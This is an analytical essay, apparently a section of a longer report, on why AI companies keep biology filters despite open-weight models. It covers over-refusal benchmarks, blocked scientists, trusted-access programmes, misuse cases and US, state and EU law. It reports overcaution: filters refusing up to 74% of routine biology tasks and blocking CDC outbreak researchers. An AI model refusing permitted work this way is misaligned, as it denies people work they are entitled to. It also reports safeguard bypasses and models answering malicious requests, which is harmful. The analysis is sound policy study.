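Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was about four months in May 2026. If Claude refuses a dangerous question today, then by next spring an attacker could probably download a model of similar ability, remove any refusals and ask it the same question unobserved. On this argument, Anthropic might as well relax its filter, because it frustrates vaccine researchers every day but delays a patient attacker by only a few months.

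The usual reply is that refusals matter most on the most capable model. Claude's refusal withholds little if a free model already answers the question well, but if only Claude can answer it, the attacker can't get that help elsewhere. Stein-Perlman makes the related point that a company only has to stop its model from being useful on top of the open, stolen and poorly protected models that already exist. That is much easier than keeping all dangerous information from everyone.

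Whether this reply works depends on the kind of help. The leading closed models still seem to have a large advantage in rare expertise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. Reflection AI found that the best open model, Kimi K3, scored 47.9% on what appears to be the same test. The two groups may have graded the answers differently, but that probably can't explain a 20-point gap.

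Open models have almost caught up in practical virology. One of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on the text-only questions of a virology troubleshooting test, far above the human experts' 21.1%. Anthropic reported about the same scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on a similar test, which may have been a different version.

Refusing to help a novice with well-known laboratory methods therefore protects the public less than it did in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their strictest safeguards. Refusal still protects the public a great deal when a skilled team wants help designing something new. This makes Anthropic's broad filter on Fable 5, which it aimed partly at well-resourced groups, easier to justify. But such groups are also the most able to run an open model themselves, so the filter's value depends on how much more capable Fable is than those models.

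Even for the easier questions, refusals on popular chatbots do some good. Many people who ask about weapons are impulsive or not very capable, and they use whatever chatbot they already have. The hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons could have tried a more permissive model, but they used one whose developer could identify them and suspend their accounts.

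The best open models are also too large to run privately on a laptop. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 90 times what a typical home computer has. An attacker could rent the hardware or use a hosting company that adds no filter. Either would cost some money and leave some record, although a determined group could overcome both obstacles.

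A four-month delay is also more valuable than it sounds, because it recurs with each new model. As long as a leading company keeps its filter, attackers have to work with capabilities that are a few months old, whereas without the filter every user would get the strongest available help immediately. Governments, DNA suppliers and vaccine developers can use those months to prepare, provided the company tells them what its newest model can do.

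This protection lasts only while the company keeps its model's weights secret. If a thief published them, the four-month gap would disappear at once. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman considered Google's security inadequate for this and called xAI's claim to be safe from non-state thieves very implausible.

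## Scientists who were blocked, and the access programmes built for them

A filter that keeps the newest biological help from attackers also keeps it from scientists. Companies accept this partly because the scientists are few. The blocks affect a small share of all chatbot use, and frustrating every virologist among a company's customers would barely affect its revenue. Companies have also built separate programmes for the professionals who lose most. But small numbers can't be the main reason for the blocks, because companies also block dangerous requests in cybersecurity, where they have far more legitimate users.

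### How much use the blocks affect

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what share of its traffic is professional biology. The closest figure is from Fable 5's launch, when fallbacks across all subjects interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. They must have interrupted close to 100% of biology sessions.

The overall figure sets a rough ceiling. If biology had caused all of those fallbacks, biology fallbacks would still have affected about 0.75% of sessions (0.05 × 0.15) after the August update cut them by about 85%. The true share is probably much lower, since cybersecurity requests also triggered fallbacks.

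OpenAI put its weekly users at more than 900 million in June 2026, so even a filter that annoyed only one in a thousand of them would annoy more than 900,000 people. Most would probably be students or patients with a passing question, who are unlikely to cancel a subscription over one refusal. A scientist who runs into the filter every day is more likely to leave.

A restriction can provoke complaints even if it affects very few people. Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on help with developing frontier AI models, which the system applied without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Users objected, and a spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The secrecy probably caused much of the anger. Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it, despite public objections from people whose opinion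 it cares about, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### What the blocks cost working biologists

Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware in Boston, said of using leading AI models in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration." The remark appears in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which introduces a test he helped write.

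*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks, most of them with data files to analyse. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research, such as a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which someone developing an antivenom might need. The other 46 are fictional, and each conceals a hazard that an agent can find only by examining the data. In one, the request looks like a standard protein-production job, but the attached file shows that the protein is a toxin.

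The researchers tested ten models in 16 configurations, each a model paired with software that lets it read files and use tools. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the company's filter, before the model began to reason about the task. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%.

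GPT-5.5 answered more than 98% of BioTIER's benign questions, so a student would hardly notice its safeguards, but a bioengineer would run into them on more than 40% of tasks. Agents are more likely to be blocked on longer jobs. If each step of a 20-step analysis had a 3% chance of triggering the filter, about 46% of the analyses would fail before the end.

The test's design partly explains why results were worse on the routine tasks. The researchers chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary, such as "pathogen", and wrote the hazardous ones to avoid it. A filter that reacts to words will therefore do badly on both. The results don't show how often real attackers disguise their requests this well. The researchers also don't treat every refusal of a routine task as a mistake. A company that wants to keep the general public away from toxin engineering might consider some of those refusals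 correct.

The results suggest that companies have used crude methods to make their chatbots more cautious. Configurations that refused more of the concealed hazards almost always refused more routine work too, with a correlation of 0.91. A filter that accurately assessed the biology should be able to refuse more hazards without refusing more routine work.

Wintermute and colleagues hope that models can do better by reasoning about the data. When they asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. These figures are preliminary because so few tasks got past the filters. GPT-5.5 also became much more likely to refuse legitimate work. In one configuration, the model itself refused 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 4% when asked to do them.

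In the most serious reported case of over-refusal, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The article, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, covers the case in one sentence and doesn't specify which Claude model the researchers used, how many requests it refused or whether the refusals delayed anything.

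The outbreak was presumably the one on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which killed three people. Reuters (2026) reported that the CDC would end its response on 24 June, nearly two months after the outbreak. Fable 5 was available for only three days of that period, from its launch on 9 June until Anthropic suspended it. Unless the block happened in those three days, it came from one of the older models, whose biology filters Anthropic intended to be much narrower.

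A few government scientists make up a negligible share of Anthropic's traffic, but blocking them in an outbreak could do more harm than blocking thousands of students. The number of people a filter inconveniences is therefore a poor measure of its harm to society, though it may be a fair measure of its harm to the company.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly innocent people

A filter can be accurate and still block far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. The following example uses invented numbers.

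Suppose people have a million conversations about biology with a chatbot in a month. Of these, 100 are malicious, 20,000 come from professional scientists, and the rest come from students, patients and the curious. A filter blocks 95% of the malicious conversations. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the conversations from students, patients and the curious, and 45% of those from scientists, because the scientists' conversations look much more like malicious ones.

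| Who is asking | Conversations | Blocked | Blocked once 90% of scientists are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Professional scientists | 20,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 979,900 | 980 | 980 |

The filter blocks 10,075 conversations, of which 9,980 are innocent. It wrongly blocks only 1% of innocent conversations, but that still amounts to about 105 for every malicious one it blocks. To make even half of its blocks correct, the company would have to wrongly block only about one in 10,500 innocent conversations while still catching as many attackers.

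The 1% average also doesn't show that wrongful blocks fall mostly on scientists, who have 2% of the conversations but get 90% of the wrongful blocks. A company that watches only the average will feel little pressure to improve.

Exempting scientists whose identity and purpose the company has checked would help far more than any likely improvement in the filter. If 90% of the scientists were exempt, wrongful blocks would fall from 9,980 to 1,880, and the filter would still catch 95 of the 100 attackers, assuming none of them got an exemption. If five attackers did get one, they would be using the model with its safeguards turned down, and the filter would catch about 90 of the other 95.

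### Five cases in which intent stayed unclear

Unlike the people in the example, real users don't have known purposes, and Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how little even a long investigation can settle about their purposes. Its five biological cases all involved working scientists who had gained access from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

Claude's classifier blocked the grant proposal on a mosquito-borne virus. The proposal described work to be done by civilian researchers, but at a military research institute. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," said Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He still found it concerning that a military institution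 was doing the research.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. This knowledge could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers worked as intended, but it is unclear whether they protected anyone, because Anthropic doesn't know what the researcher wanted.

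The filter let through the third project, a grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables immune defences. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus. Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for painkillers and other medicines, and the other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme. Claude's classifier blocked little of either project, because Anthropic had designed it to keep well-known weapons from novices. The researcher on the national programme asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. This might have been an attempt to hide a weapons project, or a laboratory's ordinary secrecy towards competitors.

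Anthropic banned the accounts in these last two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it never had to decide whether the biology was harmful. If the same scientists had been working in a country that Anthropic serves, its choice would have been much harder.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic had picked this group because it looked suspicious, so the share of dangerous projects among the general public must be far smaller.

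Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer its best biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first claim well but the second less so, because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and many scientific details, so nobody outside the company can check its reading of them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the second claim, since it sells the trusted access it recommends.

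### How scientists get access

OpenAI's arrangements go back to the safeguards it introduced with ChatGPT agent. *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an OpenAI help page, describes a programme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Those admitted get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with turning biology into a weapon and keeps monitoring for abuse. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

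In 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, and then Rosalind Biodefense, which offers the model to trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness. Governments have a separate access route. National laboratories, public-health teams, universities, companies and non-profits can be eligible for OpenAI's biodefence work, but they may not use the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access.

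Anthropic's programme grew out of several smaller exceptions. In the summer of 2026, the company offered credits for research on rare diseases and told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions. Academic and non-profit laboratories could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models, Anthropic's second-best product, while the company worked with the US government on a way to give them access to its best.

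The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". By November, life scientists could apply through it for Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days to check for misuse.

Lifting the filter may matter more to these scientists than getting the stronger model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design benchmark and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. Protein design is only one kind of work, but on this evidence a verified scientist would lose little performance by using Opus instead of Mythos.

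### Does vetting preserve the restriction?

Vetted access leaves the filter for the general public in place, and might help protect it. Before these programmes existed, a drug company that couldn't use Fable 5 had good reason to demand a weaker filter for everyone. Now Anthropic can tell the company to apply for access to Mythos instead.

How much protection remains depends on whom the companies let in. *Know Your Scientist (2026)* proposes vetting users under a model borrowed from the rules that make banks verify their customers to prevent money laundering. Research institutions already vet their staff through hiring, training and biosafety review, so an AI company could rely on that instead of guessing someone's intentions from a prompt. It would then screen the model's answers and watch for suspicious patterns over time. The company would need both identity checks and monitoring, because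 a single check won't reveal someone who gradually turns to misuse, and monitoring won't reveal who an anonymous user is.

The comparison with banks is useful, but it overstates AI companies' control over access. A scientist can still download an open-weight model if Anthropic and OpenAI turn them away, whereas someone rejected by every bank has few alternatives.

Institutions can also vouch for the wrong people. Anthropic's report gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research and would have honestly said so if asked. They would also have had real credentials and laboratories. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases also worked in credible institutions. Country restrictions would keep out most people like them, but not a scientist with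 bad intentions at an approved laboratory.

Another weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic each decide who qualifies for a product they also sell, so they lose revenue whenever they reject a suitable-looking applicant. Their descriptions of the programmes give no approval rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks are strict or a formality.

Anthropic has already made one concession on monitoring, though in cybersecurity, not biology. Some vetted security customers had agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. They can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that runs automated checks on data the customer stores. This may be harmless given the vetting, but it shows that Anthropic can make exceptions to the 30-day rule for buyers who object to it.

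Vetting also changes who remains blocked. OpenAI's special access requires a service agreement, which a large drug company will have and an independent scientist probably won't. Those still blocked will tend to be students, hobbyists, very small companies and researchers in countries the AI companies don't serve, who also bring in the least money. The low-volume explanation therefore fits better after vetting than before it, because the AI companies' most valuable biology customers are no longer blocked.

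Those customers are valuable. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* described the company's own drug discovery projects and its research partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. A pharmaceutical company might account for a tiny fraction of Claude's conversations and still be a customer Anthropic badly wants, so the number of users is a poor measure of commercial pressure.

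### Cybersecurity has more users and similar blocks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters on both cybersecurity and biology and gave the same reason for both, that the model could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. It expected the filters to frustrate some users. Programmers are among Anthropic's best customers, and nearly all of them have to think about security at some point. This suggests that companies don't block a field because it has few legitimate users, since they would then block least where they have the most.

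The cybersecurity filters have lasted too. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that its general models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 also covers cybersecurity, and OpenAI called for stronger safeguards on its next flagship. Neither company exempted cybersecurity, even though it mattered to many customers.

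Because there are so many security professionals, they seem to have got relief sooner than biologists. Anthropic had two access programmes for them by April 2026, four months before it announced the first participants in its programme for Mythos-class models in the life sciences. One, Project Glasswing, expanded to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In October Anthropic reorganised the other into three levels of access, so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. When it released Fable 5.1, it let general users look for software flaws but gave biologists nothing new.

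Safety is also an argument for treating the two groups differently. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, so giving defenders a strong model early can make everyone safer. A promising vaccine still needs years of trials, while a pathogen released in the meantime would keep spreading. Anthropic might therefore have moved faster on cybersecurity even if the two groups had been the same size.

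Low volume helps explain why Anthropic could leave most of biology blocked for two months, and perhaps why biologists waited longer for exemptions. It doesn't explain why companies blocked dangerous requests at all, since they did the same to a much larger group. If low volume were the reason, the biology filter should also weaken as drug companies become more important customers, but that hasn't happened so far. Less than two weeks after Anthropic described its work with Bristol Myers Squibb and the others, it released Fable 5.2, which kept strong biology safeguards.

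## What the law requires and what companies could be liable for

Companies might also keep their biology filters because an attack that a chatbot had helped with could lead to enormous lawsuits, which they may have worried about all along. Until someone is hurt, they face little risk of prosecution, lawsuits or fines under US law. The criminal statutes depend on what a person knew or intended, and the state AI laws mostly require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI put their first strict biology safeguards in place before any of those AI laws took effect.

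### Criminal law depends on what the company knew

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Congress passed the law in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and said it did not intend to restrict peaceful research.

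A chatbot supplies information, which isn't on that list, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the developer helped someone else commit the crime. Section 175 covers anyone who knowingly assists a foreign state or an organisation. If the attacker acted alone, the prosecutor would probably need the general federal law on aiding and abetting, which requires that the developer intended to help with the crime.

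Section 842(p) of the same title of the U.S. Code fits chatbots better because it covers information itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the law was a response to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, after which a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online within hours. The law took three Congresses to pass, partly because of worries about free speech.

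The law creates two offences. The first is distributing information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, intending the information to be used in a federal crime of violence. The second is giving someone such information while knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime. Companies can commit either offence. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, or a $500,000 fine for an organisation.

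An AI company doesn't want its customers to commit mass murder, so only the second offence is likely to matter. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to start an epidemic, and the chatbot helps, but no employee reads the message. Courts usually decide what a company knew by looking at what its employees knew. Whether a court would treat text on the company's computers as the company's knowledge appears unsettled.

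A prosecutor could prove knowledge much more easily if a human reviewer had read the conversation and the company then let the user carry on. Criminal law therefore gives a company a strong reason to cut off users whom its staff have identified as dangerous. It gives a weaker reason to build the monitoring that identifies them, although US courts generally treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it.

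Free-speech law adds another obstacle. The Supreme Court protects advocating crime unless the speaker intends to cause imminent crime and is likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that later decisions may leave more room to prosecute someone who instructs particular people in a specific offence. A chatbot that answers one user's questions about their own plan is closer to that situation than a published manual is.

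Criminal law doesn't work well as the main explanation for the refusal record. Prosecution is most plausible when a model helps with an explicit weapons request, and the flagship models do refuse those. But OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini refused few of them in RefusalBench, although the company faces the same criminal law for all its models. Companies also block many dual-use requests whose purpose they don't know, which neither statute requires. Section 175 exempts "bona fide research", yet Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 blocks vaccine researchers.

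### No general duty to report dangerous users

OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about the people who had asked ChatGPT for poisons and biological weapons, and The Decoder reports that the law did not require it to. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) treated this as the main issue in the case. OpenAI could have reported them anyway. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) listed contacting law enforcement in extreme cases among the steps OpenAI's monitoring system allowed.

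A shooting in Canada had already shown that banning a user may not be enough to prevent violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse scanners detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

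The case did not involve biology, but it bears on how much protection a refusal gives. Blocking a request or closing an account can end a company's part in a plan while leaving the person free to continue it. OpenAI built elaborate systems for refusing, which no US statute specifically demanded, and used its discretion about reporting. This does not fit the idea that legal duties were driving company behaviour, since one would then expect firms to do most where the law requires most.

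### How a lawsuit over a chatbot's answer would work

Someone injured in a biological attack could sue the chatbot's developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. They could also bring a product-liability claim, arguing that the chatbot had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Such claims can sometimes succeed without proof of carelessness, but a claimant who argues that the design was defective usually has to show that the developer could have used a safer one.

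Biology classifiers are an obvious candidate for that alternative. In 2024 a company could have argued that nobody knew how to build a practical one. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had used them for more than a year, so a company that removed its classifiers would look careless by comparison. Liability could therefore help explain why companies keep safeguards, even if it had no part in why they added them.

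Two older cases about books show what else a court would have to decide. Two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their suit in 1991, holding that product-liability law covers physical goods and not the ideas in a book. In 1997 another appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the manual, a concession no AI company would make.

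Chatbots are hard to place between these cases because a company designs the whole system, including the filters, but doesn't write or check each answer. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether the design was defective. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide.

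These suits show that a claim over a chatbot's answers can survive a company's first motion to dismiss. They establish little about biological weapons, and no court appears to have ruled on a claim that a chatbot helped someone make one. Causation would be harder to prove in such a case, because the attacker would have chosen to commit a serious crime and the company could argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a downloadable model. A plaintiff would reply that the misuse was foreseeable because the company had publicly warned of exactly this misuse.

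The company's own records could help the plaintiff prove the case. The developer of a closed chatbot may have a transcript of every question and answer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may never learn who used it. Developers of closed models therefore have more to fear from a lawsuit, and their models generally refuse more than open ones. But developers of closed models also have more capable models and more control over how people use them, so liability may not be the reason for the difference.

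### California and New York: follow your own policy

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. The law is milder than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

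The law includes biological risk in "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls this a relatively high standard. Many of the poisons users asked ChatGPT about would fall well short of it.

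The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also excludes from the definition information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a free Chinese model would have given the same answer.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes its danger thresholds and how it reduces the risks, and to comply with that framework. The law doesn't require a model to refuse anything. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this category.

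SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to biology classifiers, switching them off would break the law. A company that promised less would have fewer enforceable commitments. Anthropic's classifiers failed to run on contractors' chats until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect, but this would violate the law only if its framework covered those chats.

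A company can also change the promises in its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. SB 53 could therefore make a deliberate loosening more visible without preventing it. It might not reveal a small loosening, since a developer can let its chatbot answer a few more dual-use questions without changing its framework.

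The incident-reporting rules wouldn't reveal much either. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Biological misuse counts as an incident only if it causes actual harm, so a chatbot could give many people detailed instructions without triggering a report, as long as nobody acted on them.

New York's RAISE Act almost went further. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

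The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced those provisions with rules close to California's. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

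Less than three months after New York dropped the requirement for safeguards from a law Anthropic expected to face, the company tightened its own restrictions, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

Both states' laws leave existing legal remedies intact, so companies can still be sued. The New York act gives individuals no new right to sue over violations, but a lawyer for an injured person could use a company's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of negligence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law, and argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

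### The European Union comes closer to requiring safeguards

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure them. The Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic risks, including the danger that a model will make weapons easier to develop.

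A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. Signatories must examine four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not release a model that exceeds it. The Code lists refusal training and filtering requests and answers as examples of suitable safeguards, but it doesn't specify which questions a model must refuse or set a minimum refusal rate.

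This comes much closer to a legal requirement for refusals than anything in SB 53, because a developer must do more than describe a serious risk. The potential fines are also far larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

The French company Mistral signed the Code, and European authorities can enforce the law against it more easily than against any American firm. Its models were still among the most permissive on BioTIER, which suggests that European law is not the main reason for refusals. Mistral may have judged its models too weak to create a systemic risk, which would let it comply with lighter safeguards. In that case, the law leaves much to the developer's judgement.

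Marshall and colleagues think the EU rules put more pressure on developers to standardise how they analyse risk. The rules have affected companies' paperwork, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows, but it's much less clear that they have changed what chatbots refuse to do.

### Washington might replace the state laws

No federal statute sets safety requirements for how AI models handle biology. In December 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court to block the law, or Congress would have to override it.

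A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These rules would still mainly cover procedure and disclosure.

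Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes negotiations over a Senate proposal that would require more. It would impose a duty of care, under which companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said they concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text.

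None of these proposals appears to have become law. If Congress overrode the state laws without adopting a duty of care, some of the developers' promises would no longer be enforceable, but the criminal statutes would still apply. Whether injured people could still sue would depend on the wording of the federal law.

### Safeguards before and after the rules

If the AI laws had caused the refusals, the main safeguards should have appeared after the laws took effect, or at least shortly before. The table compares the dates.

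| When | Change in biology safeguards | AI rules on biological risk in force |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic runs its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | None |
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI protects GPT-5; xAI announces filters | EU duties begin, without fines |
| June 2026 | Anthropic blocks most biology on Fable 5 | EU duties and SB 53 |
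| May to July 2026 | Google's model refuses more; OpenAI's and xAI's refuse less | EU duties and SB 53 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's filter | EU duties, now with fines, and SB 53 |

The companies' first strict safeguards came before the binding rules. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it was increasing its safety testing, and Fortune reported that the reason was the risk that upcoming models would soon help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month later (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*), more than two months before California's governor signed SB 53. The 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House came earlier but weren't binding.

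California's SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, and the New York act repeats it. The lawmakers were mainly trying to make those disclosures consistent and require them of every large developer.

The changes in 2026 don't show a clear effect of the law either. Google tightened its filter by early July, a month before the EU could start issuing fines, as one would expect from a company preparing for enforcement. But OpenAI and xAI faced the same deadline, and their models' refusal rates fell in the same weeks.

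The test has an obvious weakness, because companies can prepare for a law before it applies. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so developers had more than a year's notice of the August 2025 date. SB 1047 had also passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. Companies may have done some of their work on classifiers to prepare for regulation, or to persuade lawmakers that stricter rules were unnecessary. Even so, none of these laws required the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI chose, and Anthropic's went well beyond publishing a policy.

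### Fear of what would follow an attack

The timing test can't rule out another legal motive, the fear of being sued for negligence. Negligence law is much older than chatbots, so a company could have feared a lawsuit from the day it launched one. Its exposure would grow as its models became more capable of helping an attacker, regardless of new legislation. That would fit with Anthropic protecting Opus 4 before the weaker Sonnet 4.

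An example with invented numbers shows why this fear could matter more than the fines. Suppose an attack killed 10,000 people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, or $50 billion in total. If a company had a one in 1,000 chance of facing this in a given year, its expected cost would be $50 million a year, or 50 times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

The same example shows the limits of liability as a motive. A company worth $20 billion can't pay $50 billion, so at $5 million per death its losses would stop growing after 4,000 deaths. Fear of being sued would give it no more reason to prevent an attack that killed a million people than one that killed 4,000. Yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies concentrate on the most catastrophic attacks.

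If liability is the main concern, large, rich companies should also be the most cautious, because they have the most to lose. Yet Amazon's Nova Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rarely refused RefusalBench's openly malicious requests. Those models are less capable than the leading ones, so their developers may have thought a successful attack unlikely. But answering such requests has little commercial value, so a company seriously worried about a lawsuit could easily have reduced the risk by refusing them.

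The companies' public warnings are ambiguous evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that they can't rule out their models helping a novice make a weapon. A plaintiff could quote this to prove that the harm was foreseeable, so a cautious lawyer might have preferred silence. But a company that had warned of the danger and built safeguards against it could tell a jury it had behaved responsibly.

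Companies also have reason to expect that the government would act without waiting for a lawsuit or a new statute. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that took Fable 5 off the market over a single cybersecurity bypass. It would probably respond far more harshly to a chatbot that had helped with a biological attack. A developer could reasonably fear losing permission to sell its best models, which would hurt it more than any current penalty under the state AI laws.

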